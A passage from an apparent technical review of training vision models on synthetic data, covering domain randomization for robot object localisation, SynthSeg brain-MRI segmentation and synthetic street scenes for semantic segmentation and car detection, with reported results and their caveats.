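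The camera varied much less. The researchers placed it roughly where the real webcam stood, and the program moved it within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 centimetres, turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and changed its field of view by up to 5%. These ranges only had to cover the error in placing the camera by eye. The images therefore had unrealistic colours but exact object shapes and a nearly correct viewpoint.

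For the test, the researchers took 480 webcam pictures of eight geometric objects, including a cone, a cube and a tetrahedron. Each object appeared alone in 20 pictures, with distractors in another 20, and partly hidden in the last 20. A grid on the table gave the true positions. The researchers did not control the lighting or clear away the tape and wires on the floor.

On real images, the error averaged over the eight objects was about 1.0 centimetre for an object alone, 1.2 with distractors and 1.6 when something partly hid the object. Tobin and colleagues describe this as accuracy to within 1.5 centimetres. On simulated images, the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres. The errors on real images may be slightly understated, because the researchers tried six combinations of training settings in each experiment and reported the best.

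This was accurate enough for a robot using two of the most reliable networks to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter. Another network learned to find a can of Spam among simulated geometric shapes, and the robot used it to pick the real can from among other groceries in 9 of 10 attempts.

### Which variations mattered

Tobin and colleagues removed some of the variations one at a time, training on 20,000 images in each case. The table gives the average error, in centimetres, on real pictures.

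| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variations | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera always in the same place | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving distractors out of the training images barely changed the error when the object was alone, but quadrupled it when other objects were present. Those training images didn't cover tables with several objects, so the network didn't have to learn which object to look for. Distractors on the floor were unnecessary, perhaps because the random floor textures had already trained the network to ignore that part of the image.

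To test the effect of texture variety, the researchers kept the number of images at 10,000 and limited the number of combinations of textures and lighting. Error rose significantly with fewer than 1,000 combinations. With 1,000 combinations, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000, so in small datasets varying the textures and lighting helped more than varying the arrangement of the objects.

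Tobin and colleagues expected the networks to need pretraining on real photographs. Pretraining helped when synthetic images were scarce. A pretrained network was fairly accurate after 5,000 of them and kept improving up to about 50,000. With enough synthetic images, though, networks that started from random weights did nearly as well, and for some objects they did best. The choice of pretrained encoder had made an enormous difference for estimating depth from a single photograph, but that task requires far more knowledge of the world than finding one known shape on one known table.

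Ani, Basevi and Leonardis (2020), in *Quantifying the Use of Domain Randomization*, tabulated 19 later studies and found that most used flat colours, the simplest kind of texture. They then compared ten kinds of random texture on a similar task, locating a cracker box in front of photographs of rooms. Zigzags, stripes and checkerboards all gave lower errors than flat colours or gradients. Against a plain black background, the choice of texture hardly mattered, probably because the box was easy to pick out anyway.

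The best textures were also the most similar to the box's real packaging, as measured in the features of a network trained on photographs. Similarity was a less reliable guide for textures with heavy added noise. Ani and colleagues suggest using this measure to choose textures before training, which would bring some realism back into the choice of random patterns. However, their test images were renders with scanned packaging, so the experiment doesn't show how much patterned textures help on photographs.

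### Is the real world one more variation?

Tobin and colleagues hypothesized that, if the simulator varies enough, the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation". Taken literally, this is almost certainly false. Arjovsky expects renders and photographs not to overlap even when the simulator is randomized. The measured errors also count against it. If photographs were just more draws from the generator, the error on them would have been 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, as in simulation, but it was two to five times as large.

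Transfer can still work if the network learns features that the randomized factors don't affect. Split the generator's random numbers into s, the position of the object, and n, everything that should not matter, such as colours and lamps. The image is x = R(s, n), and the label depends only on s. Because the program draws n independently of s, knowing n says nothing about the label:

p(y | n) = p(y)

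Suppose instead that every training image has the same lamp on the left of the table. Objects further left are then brighter, and a network could read the position from the brightness. This shortcut would work perfectly in simulation and fail as soon as someone opened the blinds. When the lamps move at random, brightness no longer gives away the position, and a network that relies on the object's outline makes smaller errors in training. Ideally, its internal features Φ end up nearly the same under any two settings n and n′:

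Φ(R(s, n)) ≈ Φ(R(s, n′))

Transfer also requires a real photograph of an object at position s to produce roughly these features, even though no value of n reproduces the photograph. Training can't guarantee this. It is plausible for outlines, which a photograph and a crude render share, but less so where real images vary in ways the simulated images didn't, such as in motion blur.

Arjovsky describes two ways a model might succeed on images outside the range of its training data. First, its output may change little when the image changes a little, in which case it helps to make the renders reasonably close to real images. Second, the model may build its answer from parts, so it can handle new combinations of familiar parts. He also proposes looking for a single predictor that is optimal in every simulated environment, because a correlation found only under some simulator settings is unlikely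 to hold in reality.

### A theory for robots that act

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved that domain randomization can work without any real training data. Their theory concerns control policies, which choose a robot's actions, and not perception. It treats the simulator as a set U of environments that differ in physical properties such as friction, and assumes that one of them, M*, is the real world. Training finds the policy π with the highest average reward over U. The gap is the reward lost in the real world by using π instead of the best possible policy for M*:

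Gap(π) = V*(M*) − V^π(M*)

In a task of H steps, the gap could be as large as H. Chen and colleagues show that it grows only about as fast as √H if U is finite or varies smoothly enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap in a 10,000-step task would be about 100 units of reward out of 10,000, or 1%. If U is finite and its environments are clearly different from one another, the gap grows no faster than log³ H. One condition is that the robot can always get from any state to any other in a limited time. Otherwise, the robot might be unable to undo an early mistake, and the gap could grow in proportion to H.

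The result depends on memory. A policy with memory can act, observe how the environment responds, infer which environment it is in and adapt. A perception model that receives a single photograph can't experiment like this. It can infer some conditions from the picture, such as the colour of the light. For anything the picture doesn't reveal, it has to give the answer that is best on average over the training set, which may be wrong for that picture.

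Arjovsky doubts the assumption that U contains the real world for images. The importance of coverage does carry over to perception, and so does a practical habit that Chen and colleagues describe. Engineers usually calibrate a simulator to the real system first and then randomize around that starting point, much as Tobin and colleagues did with the camera.

### Brain scans in random shades of grey

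Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can make the same brain look very different depending on the scanner's settings. The white matter inside the brain is brighter than the grey matter of the cortex in a T1-weighted scan, but darker in a T2-weighted scan. Hospitals also often record thick slices to save time, which blurs together whatever lies within a slice. A network that learns to outline brain structures in one kind of scan generally fails on another, and labelling new scans by hand takes an expert a long time.

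Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, trained a single network for all these kinds of scan without showing it a real scan. Their generator starts from label maps, three-dimensional grids that assign each small cube, or voxel, to a structure such as the hippocampus. Experts drew 20 of the maps by hand. Software produced the other 1,000 by outlining structures in scans of young adults and of older people, some with Alzheimer's disease.

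For each training image, the program picks a map at random and rotates, stretches, shears and shifts it. It then bends the map smoothly, without tearing or folding it. Next, it draws an average brightness and a spread for each structure k, and fills every voxel v that belongs to k with a random value:

μₖ ~ U(0, 255), σₖ ~ U(0, 35), G(v) ~ N(μₖ, σₖ²)

White matter might have an average brightness of 180 and grey matter 90 in one image, and 60 and 200 in the next. Each is brighter than the other in half of all images, so the network can't tell them apart by which is brighter and has to rely on boundaries, shapes and positions.

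The program then imitates scanner flaws. It multiplies the image by a smooth random pattern to mimic uneven brightness, changes the contrast, chooses a slice direction and thickness, and blurs the image to match. Half the time it adds patches of damaged white matter, and half the time it removes the tissue outside the brain, as some hospital software does. Training ran for 300,000 steps, each with a new image, and took about seven days on one graphics processor.

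The synthetic images look like nothing a scanner would produce, but their anatomy comes from real people. As with the blocks on the table, the generator randomizes appearance and keeps shape realistic. Drawing each image from its label map also makes it safer to use label maps made by software. If the software traced the edge of a structure slightly wrong, the synthetic image has the same error, so image and label still agree.

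### Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of scan

The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted region A and the reference region B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If a network marks 1,000 voxels as hippocampus, the reference marks 1,200 and they share 900, the score is 2 × 900 / (1,000 + 1,200) = 0.82. Billot and colleagues compared SynthSeg with a network of the same design trained on real T1 scans. They also tested two methods that adapt a network to each new kind of scan, and SAMSEG, an older statistical program that fits a model of the brain to each scan separately. The table shows the higher of the two adaptation methods' scores.

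| Test scans | SynthSeg | Trained on real T1 scans | Adaptation methods | SAMSEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, same collection as the hand-labelled training scans | 0.88 | 0.91 | – | 0.85 |
| T1, four other collections | 0.84–0.88 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.81–0.86 |
| T2 | 0.86 | – | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Scans for planning deep brain stimulation | 0.86 | – | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Proton density | 0.84 | – | 0.80 | 0.81 |
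| FLAIR, 5 mm slices | 0.78 | – | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| CT (X-ray), 3 mm slices | 0.76 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The network trained on real scans was slightly more accurate than SynthSeg on scans like those in its training set. On T1 scans from other sources, SynthSeg's Dice score was higher by an average of 0.025. Billot and colleagues gave no scores for the network trained on real scans on other kinds of scan because it cannot segment them. For those, they compared SynthSeg with adaptation methods, which need retraining for every new kind of scan, and with SAMSEG, which takes about 15 minutes per scan while SynthSeg takes ten seconds.

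Billot and colleagues tuned the generator's ranges on a few real scans, including T2 and stimulation-planning scans of three people from the collection they later used for testing. This makes the tests on those two scan types less independent than the others. They used no proton-density, FLAIR or CT scans for tuning. The FLAIR result is the strongest because it covers 2,393 scans, while the CT result comes from only six people.

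Valabregue, Khemir and colleagues (2026), in *SIAM*, later measured how badly a network trained on real scans can fail. FastSurfer was trained on more than 1,000 real T1 scans labelled by the standard program FreeSurfer. On grey matter, it scored 96.7% on high-quality scans of young adults, 73.1% on scans from an unusually strong magnet and 26.3% on newborns. SynthSeg scored 84.8%, 80.4% and 82.4% on the same three groups. FastSurfer's score on the young adults is inflated because FreeSurfer also produced the reference labels it was scored against, but its drop on newborns is too large for that to explain.

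### Realistic ranges against unrealistic ones

Billot and colleagues also trained versions of SynthSeg on synthetic images that imitated each kind of test scan. If realistic appearance helped, these specialised networks should have done better than the general one.

| Change to the generator | Average change in Dice, in points |
|---|---|
| Imitate the target's resolution | −1.4 |
| Imitate the target's resolution and tissue brightness | −2.6 |
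| Slightly narrower brightness ranges | about 0 |
| Much narrower brightness ranges (averages of 50 to 200) | −2.1 |
| No uneven brightness | −3.7 |
| No deformation of the label maps | −4.3 |

The specialised networks did worse, even though the researchers retrained them for every target. One explanation Billot and colleagues give is that the generator's model of a scan is wrong in its details. For example, brightness values in real tissue don't follow an exact bell curve. A generator with a narrow range can therefore miss the real scans, while one with a wide range is more likely to produce something close to them. Because the experiment compares broad variety with imperfect realism, it can't show how well a perfect MRI simulator would do.

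The generator's ranges need to be wide, but narrowing them slightly made no difference. *Comprehensive analysis of synthetic learning applied to neonatal brain MRI segmentation* likewise says that the choice of settings is key, and that the variations must be large but need not be biologically plausible. *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI* (2025) says that scanner flaws are usually simulated crudely and made much stronger than in real scans.

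Variety in anatomy was harder to simulate. With a single label map, SynthSeg already scored between 0.68 and 0.80, and on most test sets its scores levelled off at five maps, but these maps all came from the same hand-labelled collection. Adding the 1,000 software-made maps raised scores by about 2 points on the two collections of older people, and by 4.7 points on the 30 people with the most enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Smooth random bending evidently doesn't turn a typical brain into a badly shrunken one. Leaving out the simulated lesions also lowered scores most on the older people's scans.

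### What SynthSeg misses

Software built on SynthSeg soon went into use. *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis* presents SynthSeg+, which works better than SynthSeg on flawed hospital scans, flags its own likely failures and was tested on more than 15,000 clinical scans. *MICAFlow*, a program that prepares brain scans for analysis, runs SynthSeg on every scan to locate the brain and its tissues. Other researchers have adapted SynthSeg's method to blood vessels and cell nuclei, and *ReSeg* (2026) adapts it to abdominal organs.

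Wider use and closer testing also revealed errors that randomising brightness can't fix. The 1,000 software-made maps came from FreeSurfer, which regularly labels part of the claustrum, a thin neighbouring structure, as putamen. Valabregue and colleagues explain that random boundary errors do little harm in synthetic training, but the network learns an error that recurs in every map as part of the structure's shape. A depth model likewise learns the consistent errors of the teacher model that labels its training images.

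Tissues missing from the label maps cause a related problem. The dura mater, a membrane around the brain, looks similar to grey matter in T1 scans, so models that have no label for it often classify it as cortex. Billot and colleagues had the same problem with missing labels when they applied SynthSeg to the heart, because their 13 heart maps left the surrounding organs blank. They filled the gaps by grouping nearby voxels of similar brightness into extra regions, and the network then scored 0.84 on MRI and 0.88 on CT.

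Valabregue and colleagues' own model, SIAM, starts from only six maps of the whole head. Labelling each person in detail took several weeks. To get enough variety from so few heads, the program also thickens or thins individual tissues in steps of a quarter of a millimetre. On hand-labelled scans, SIAM scored 90.2% for the putamen and SynthSeg 85.1%. On another collection, whose putamen labels came from FreeSurfer, SIAM scored 86.8% and SynthSeg 89.2%. The order reversed because FreeSurfer's labels contain a mistake, and a model that makes the same mistake scores higher against them.

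The change in thickness matters for measuring disease. Valabregue and colleagues tested several programs on simulated scans in which the cortex had thinned by between 0.1 and 1 millimetre. The average error in the estimated loss of grey matter was 68% for SynthSeg, 46% for SuperSynth (a newer model from the same team), 31% for GOUHFI (a higher-resolution relative from 2025) and 24% for SIAM. SIAM also works at a finer resolution than SynthSeg, so the new variations in thickness may not explain all of the improvement.

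Billot and colleagues found that SynthSeg does detect shrinkage of the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease, but separating two groups by a structure that has shrunk a lot is easier than measuring a fraction of a millimetre of thinning in one person. The difference in hippocampal volume between 50 patients and 50 healthy people was 1.40 standard deviations when measured with SynthSeg and 1.38 with FreeSurfer. On 5 mm FLAIR scans of the same people, the difference was still 1.24 with SynthSeg, but 0.53 with SAMSEG.

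Disease can also add things that no healthy label map contains. *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection* (Roberts, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) extended a SynthSeg-style generator to draw random lesions into 1,033 healthy maps. The program renders each brain with and without the lesion, using the same random scanner settings, so the difference between the two images shows exactly what the lesion changed. It also makes every lesion visible, so that the network isn't trained to find something that isn't in the image.

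Training with random lesions raised the Dice score from 0.18 to 0.37 for strokes on real T1 scans, and from 0.23 to 0.54 for brain tumours. For small white-matter lesions on FLAIR scans, the score barely changed, from 0.255 to 0.259. The network trained without lesions had to use a different rule to flag lesions, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of training with them. All these scores use the best possible detection threshold for each dataset, which nobody in a hospital would know. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect only conditions that resemble something the generator draws.

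### When randomization does harm

Randomizing a factor removes any information it carried about the label, which helps when the factor is misleading and hurts when it is reliable. Tobin and colleagues' networks never learned the colour of their target, so they could find an object next to others of the same colour. But if a factory's parts were always red, ignoring colour would throw away an easy clue. Randomizing people's height would be worse when estimating depth from a single photograph, because it would remove a clue to the true scale.

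Ani and colleagues tested this drawback directly. They got the lowest error by training on the box's real packaging rather than on random textures. When the target's appearance is known and won't change, randomizing it only makes the task harder. Results from SynthSeg's specialised versions suggest the opposite, but their builders had to estimate the target's appearance with an imperfect model, while Ani and colleagues had an exact scan of it.

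Randomization probably also uses up some of a network's capacity and slows its learning. A network with a fixed number of weights has to handle thousands of colour schemes that won't occur in use, and it needs enough training images to learn to ignore them. Ani and colleagues warn that careless sampling wastes computation and may hinder training, but they didn't measure this, and neither did the experiments with blocks or brain scans. A proper test would train small and large networks on narrow and wide ranges for different lengths of time, and check whether the wide range reduces the small networks' accuracy more. In the stereo experiments, training on a wide range of camera spacings gave a higher error on ETH3D than training on a narrow range suited to that dataset, which may be a sign of this effect.

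SynthSeg's deficit on familiar T1 scans, 0.88 against 0.91, may result from this breadth, but it could equally come from the crude images, since imitating the target more closely lowered accuracy on average. The deficit also shrinks as slices get thicker and almost disappears at 7 millimetres, where even a network trained on real scans has little fine detail to use.

Later tests on cars in street scenes and on manufactured objects compared randomization with more realistic scenes. In medical imaging, some researchers have trained on randomized images and real scans in turn. *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields* (2025), which deals with blurry scans from very weak magnets, trains on randomized images first and then fine-tunes on real ones, a sequence that had improved results in earlier work. It avoids mixing real and synthetic scans in one training run, on the grounds that this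 generally lowers accuracy.

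## Street scenes: from game footage to generated cities

A driving system has to work out which parts of a camera image are road, pavement or people. Semantic segmentation does this by assigning every pixel to one class from a fixed list. The model has no second view to match against, so it has to recognise what it sees. Mayer and colleagues called realism overrated for optical flow but warned that this might not hold for recognition. Researchers have tested that question longest on street scenes.

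The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it is the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Suppose 1,000 pixels show a bus and the model marks 800 pixels as bus, 600 of them correctly. The union is 1,000 + 800 − 600 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 600 / 1,200 = 50%. Mean IoU averages this over all classes, so trains count as much as roads, although roads fill far more of the picture.

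### Two synthetic cities and a real one

Most of these tests use Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs with 2,975 training images, 500 validation images and 19 classes. Labelling one image by hand took about 90 minutes. Researchers train a model on synthetic streets and score it on the validation images. *CoPT* (2025) says this imitates common practice in industry, where companies build their own synthetic datasets.

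The best-known training set, GTA5, consists of 24,966 frames from the game Grand Theft Auto V. Artists built the game's city by hand, so GTA5 serves here as a comparison for procedural generation. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) had no access to the game's code, so they placed a program between the game and the graphics hardware to record which shape, texture and shading routine produced each pixel. Each combination of the three almost always belongs to one kind of object, so once a person had labelled a patch, software could copy the label to patches with the same combination in other frames. Labelling the whole set took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per image.

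SYNTHIA, the other common training set, has 9,400 images of a virtual city built from ready-made models. Researchers usually score models trained on it for only 16 classes, as *OMUDA* (2025) does.

Richter and colleagues first used the game to supplement real photographs. On CamVid, a smaller set of street photographs, adding the game images raised the mean IoU from 65.0% to 68.9%. Training on the game images and a third of the real labels worked as well as training on all the real labels alone. On KITTI, with only 100 real training images, the IoU for pedestrians rose from 1.0% to 29.7%.

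### How far the gap has closed

The table shows mean IoU on Cityscapes for three generations of network. The 2017 figures come from *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026), the 2018 figures from *Synscapes* (Wrenninge and Unger, 2018), and the 2025 figures from *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025).

| Network | GTA5 only | GTA5 and unlabelled Cityscapes photographs | Cityscapes with real labels |
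|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network, with adaptation methods from 2018–2019 | 37.1% | 42.4–46.5% | – |
| DeepLab v3+, 2018 | 32.2% | – | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 encoder, large, 2025 | 71.8% | 79.8% | 85.0% |

Networks trained on GTA5 instead of real labels scored 44 points lower in 2018 and 13 points lower in 2025. The game images had not changed, so the gap narrowed because networks and training methods improved. The size of a synthetic-to-real gap therefore depends as much on the network as on the renders. Much of the improvement is probably due to pretrained encoders, which also made the largest difference in estimating depth from one photograph. When Englert and Dubbelman changed only the encoder in their adapted model, the score ranged from 72.5% with an encoder trained on ImageNet photographs to 79.1% with DINOv2.

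The middle column shows the effect of unsupervised domain adaptation, which means training on labelled renders and unlabelled photographs together. Most current methods train a student on a teacher's pseudo-labels, as some point trackers do, alongside the exact synthetic labels. In the common version, the loss is

L = L_syn + q · L_real

where q is the share of pixels in the photograph for which the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold, typically 0.968. If 70% of the pixels pass, the photograph gets a weight of 0.7. Early in training, when the teacher is unsure, photographs count for little.

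Methods that use only confident pixels give the student few examples of what is hard for the teacher to classify. Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026), in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use the Segment Anything Model, which outlines regions without naming them. If all the confident pixels inside an outline have the same class, the whole region gets that label. Together with a second change that makes the network's internal representation of each class more stable, this added 1.3 points to a strong baseline on GTA5 and 1.4 on SYNTHIA.

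Some of the remaining 5 points may have nothing to do with synthetic images. Englert and Dubbelman trained a model on labelled photographs from several street datasets other than Cityscapes, and it did notably worse than one trained on Cityscapes labels. They suspect that the datasets follow different labelling conventions, a difference that better rendering would not remove.

### What the unlabelled photographs add

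Adaptation helps less when the synthetic data are larger and more diverse. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025), its advantage over training on renders alone fell from 8 points to 2 as the synthetic data improved in these ways. A model trained on three synthetic datasets together scored 79.7%, though its training used no street photographs after pretraining. This is almost the same as the score for GTA5 with unlabelled Cityscapes photographs in the table above, so adding more varied synthetic data helped about as much as adding real photographs.

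A few real labels helped more than either. Englert and colleagues adapted a model from synthetic images, then trained it on labels for about 186 photographs, one sixteenth of the Cityscapes training set. It reached 85%, the same as a model trained on all 2,975. A similar model trained with the same labels but no synthetic images scored 83.5%, so the synthetic images contributed about 1.5 points.

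Hofmeijer and colleagues point to a possible reason why so few labels help so much. Detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. A few photographs may be enough to correct those combinations, while learning the simple features from scratch would take many more.

### Why trains fail

Average scores hide large differences between classes. The 2017 network in the table scored 82.5% on vegetation and 0.1% on trains. Adaptation greatly improved scores on the large, common classes. With one 2019 method, the score for roads rose from 53.8% to 92.3% and for cars from 44.1% to 84.3%. The score for trains reached only 2.2%, and for riders it fell from 35.3% to 27.2%.

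Rarity explains much of this. *VADRA* (Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani, 2018) reports that 6 of 20 Cityscapes classes make up about 90% of the labelled pixels. A network can label most pixels correctly without ever predicting a train, and a teacher network that never predicts trains can't produce pseudo-labels for them. Many recent methods counter this by training more often on images that contain rare classes.

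Wrenninge and Unger's results help separate the effect of rare classes from the effect of unrealistic appearance. They trained DeepLab v3+ on GTA5 and tested it on other GTA5 images, so there was no synthetic-to-real gap, but it still scored 0.02% on trains. The game has too few trains for the model to learn from, and restyling its frames to look like photographs would not add any.

### Cars scattered at random

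*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues, 2018) compared realistic and varied training images for detecting cars. The realistic images came from Virtual KITTI, a digital copy of five videos from the real KITTI dataset, with the buildings and cars in the same places. The varied images came from domain randomization. A program placed up to 14 cars, drawn from 36 models, at random positions and angles and covered them in textures from unrelated photographs. It added floating cones and spheres as distractors, lit the scene with 1 to 12 random lights and put a random photograph in the background.

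They trained three detectors on each dataset and tested them on 500 real KITTI images, counting only cars that were fairly large and not much cut off by the image edge. The score is average precision (AP), which combines the share of predicted boxes that are right with the share of real cars the detector finds. A box counts as right if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 50%.

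| Detector | Random scenes | Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 |

Training on the random scenes gave better results than training on Virtual KITTI with two detectors and slightly worse results with the best one. After fine-tuning on 6,000 real images, Faster R-CNN reached 98.5 AP when pretrained on random scenes, 96.9 when pretrained on Virtual KITTI and 96.4 when trained on real images only. In the ablation, keeping the lighting fixed lowered AP the most, from 73.7 to 67.6. Removing the random textures lowered it to 69.0, and removing the distractors lowered it by only about a point.

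The comparison favors the random scenes, though, because Tremblay and colleagues generated 100,000 of them and used only 2,500 images from Virtual KITTI. A follow-up study by an overlapping team at NVIDIA used more of Virtual KITTI, and the ranking changed.

### Keeping cars on the road

In the follow-up, *Structured Domain Randomization* (Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues, 2018), the program still varies almost everything but places objects where they belong. It picks one of about 20 scenarios s, such as a rural two-lane road. The scenario determines the ranges of global settings g, including the road's curves, the time of day and the camera angle. These settings shape a set of parallel curves c for the lanes, pavements and verges, and each curve receives suitable objects o. The probability of a scene is then

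p(s) · p(g | s) · ∏ p(cᵢ | g) · ∏ p(oⱼ | cᵢ)

Plain domain randomization lacks the last factor, which places vehicles in lanes, spaced apart and facing along the road, and pedestrians on pavements.

Prakash and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on several datasets and tested it on 7,500 real KITTI images, this time requiring a 70% overlap. KITTI's "hard" set adds small, distant and largely hidden cars to the easy ones. Sim 200k is another collection of frames from Grand Theft Auto V.

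| Training set | Images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI, direct copies only | 2,200 | 49.6 | 44.8 | 33.6 |
| Virtual KITTI, with added variations | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Sim 200k | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Random scenes | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Structured random scenes | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Training on random scenes worked better than training on the direct copies of KITTI for easy cars, but much worse than training on the full Virtual KITTI. This suggests that the earlier result depended on using only a small part of Virtual KITTI. Adding structure to the random scenes more than doubled the score on the hard set. A distant car may cover only a few pixels, and a detector can hardly recognise it without using its position in a traffic lane as a cue.

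Adding more unstructured images did not make up for their lack of structure. On a smaller test set, AP for hard cars was 43.7 after training on 1,000 structured images and 25.6 after training on 100,000 unstructured ones. Performance also levelled off with structured images, at around 10,000.

Besides context, the structured scenes differed from the random ones in having ordinary car paint and plausible road surfaces instead of pasted photographs. The ablation is clearer evidence that context matters, because replacing the three-dimensional street with flat background photographs lowered accuracy. Removing random changes in colour saturation lowered it more. Lighting, the most important factor in the random scenes, mattered less in the structured ones, so how much a feature helps evidently depends on what else is in the generator.

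Prakash and colleagues also conclude that varied scenarios are important, but their evidence for this is weaker. Training on rural roads alone gave 46.0, while training on urban roads alone gave 51.9, barely below the 52.5 for the full mixture, so most of the benefit came from including urban roads.

Training on 70,000 real photographs from BDD100K, a driving dataset recorded elsewhere, did no better than training on the structured scenes, scoring 45.6 on the hard KITTI cars. Training on 6,000 real images from KITTI itself scored 88.8, so the structured scenes were still far from replacing photographs of the target setting.

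### Learning the layout

Someone had to choose all those probabilities by hand. Meta-Sim, from 2019, starts with a similar set of hand-written rules and trains a network to adjust scene properties such as the cars' positions and orientations. This training aims to make the collection of rendered images resemble a collection of unlabelled real ones. If a few labelled photographs are available, Meta-Sim can also use a detector's accuracy on them as feedback, much as AutoFlow did when searching for good settings for optical flow. In the original version, the rules still determine which objects can appear, so learning the layout can correct how often something occurs but can't add an object that nobody modelled.

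Training scenes can also be chosen for their difficulty rather than their match to reality. Khirodkar and colleagues argue that drawing every setting uniformly wastes computing time on easy, nearly identical pictures. Their system trains a policy to choose the settings on which the model currently does worst, and in practice the policy placed more objects far from the camera. In a toy test of naming the colours of spheres, training only on small spheres gave perfect accuracy, but training only on large ones did not. However, hard examples are useful only if they are also possible, and a policy of this kind could favour cases that never occur.

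### A new street for every image

Game cities are finite, so a camera driven through one will eventually film the same buildings again, and each further image adds less. In *Procedural Modeling and Physically Based Rendering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Tsirikoglou, Kronander and colleagues (2017) instead built a new street for every image. Their program generates roads, buildings, traffic lights and poles from random parameters, and takes cars, people and signs from a small library of models. To save work, it creates only objects that the camera can see directly or that affect the image through shadows and reflections. A path tracer then renders the scene, including motion blur and lens effects.

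A network trained on 25,000 such images and no real ones scored 36.9% on the 16 Cityscapes classes the generator covered, compared with 31.1% for training on GTA5 and 20.7% for SYNTHIA. The team had put most of its effort into eight classes, including roads, signs and bicycles, and its network scored highest on seven of them. It did worse than the GTA5 network on buildings and vegetation, where the game's artists had provided more variety. The gains matched the team's effort quite closely, which is useful when the important classes are known in advance.

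Wrenninge and Unger, two of the same researchers, then produced Synscapes, another 25,000 unique streets rendered with a more detailed camera model. They trained DeepLab v3+ on each dataset and tested it on Cityscapes.

| Synthetic training set | Synthetic only | After fine-tuning on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.6% |
| SYNTHIA | 32.7% | 77.5% |
| GTA5 | 32.2% | 77.6% |
| Synscapes | 50.4% | 78.9% |

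Wrenninge and Unger see this as strong evidence that realism matters. Synscapes is clearly the better training set, but the experiment doesn't show that rendering is the reason. They designed Synscapes to resemble Cityscapes in structure and content, and every image shows a different street. GTA5 has neither advantage. On KITTI, which looks different, a detector trained on Synscapes alone scored 0.092 on a stricter version of average precision, against 0.456 for one trained on KITTI. The light was just as realistic in both tests. Isolating the effect of lighting would require rendering the same streets twice, once with a path tracer and once with a game engine.

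Fine-tuning nearly erased the differences between the datasets. Even their lead over training on real images alone is doubtful, because DeepLab's original developers had released a model that scored 78.8% on the same photographs without any of these renders. Some of the apparent gain may only make up for a weaker baseline.

Trains remained a problem in Synscapes, but for a different reason than in GTA5. The network scored 90% on Synscapes' own trains but 5% on real ones. It had seen plenty of trains, but Synscapes has few basic models of each object, and learning them well did not prepare the network for real trains.

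### Repainting the renders

Another approach, image translation, changes the rendered images instead of the generator. A network learns to make renders look more like photographs, and developers keep the original labels. This can reduce only the appearance gap, and it works only if nothing in the image moves or changes class. If the photographs have more trees than the renders, the network may learn to paint leaves onto empty sky. Those pixels would still be labeled as sky, so the renders would lose the exact labels that justified using them.

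In 2021, Stephan Richter, who had led the work on GTA5, and two colleagues tried to prevent this with a method for making the game's images more photorealistic. They gave their network the game's data on depth, surfaces and materials, and compared renders with photographs in patches that had similar contents. They reported that the resulting pictures were more realistic and more stable than those from earlier methods, but a more convincing picture is not necessarily a better training example. Tsirikoglou and colleagues had argued in 2017 that building realism into the generator was better than adding it afterwards.

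Researchers now use video models to repaint simulated footage. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA benchmark for tracking people, robots and forklifts across many cameras, mostly in simulated warehouses. The team passed some of the rendered video through Cosmos Transfer 2.5, a generative model that also takes an outline of the video's edges and a written description of the desired look. The output keeps the same geometry, so the bounding boxes and depth maps still apply. Any change in accuracy should be due to appearance alone, which makes this a better experiment than comparing two unrelated datasets.

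The benchmark includes a hidden test set from two real warehouses, but the paper gives no scores on it. Its published rankings are from 2024 and 2025, when all the test footage was synthetic. It is therefore unknown whether the repainted videos improve tracking in a real warehouse. One reason they might not is that Cosmos Transfer handles each camera separately, so the same forklift could look different in two views, making it harder for a tracking system to recognise it in both.

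PASTA, a much simpler method, does have a measured benefit. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. PASTA found that the amplitudes of the finest waves vary less between synthetic images than between real ones, probably because renders have a narrower range of textures. The method multiplies the amplitudes by random noise during training but leaves the phases unchanged, so outlines stay in place and the labels remain valid.

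Hofmeijer and colleagues report that these alterations significantly improved object detection on real images, especially when combined with ordinary random changes to colour and geometry. The alterations make the pictures differ from one another in a way that real photographs do, without making them look more like photographs. The review cites several other studies in which added variation helped detectors more than added visual realism.

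## Manufactured objects: when better rendering and a few real images pay

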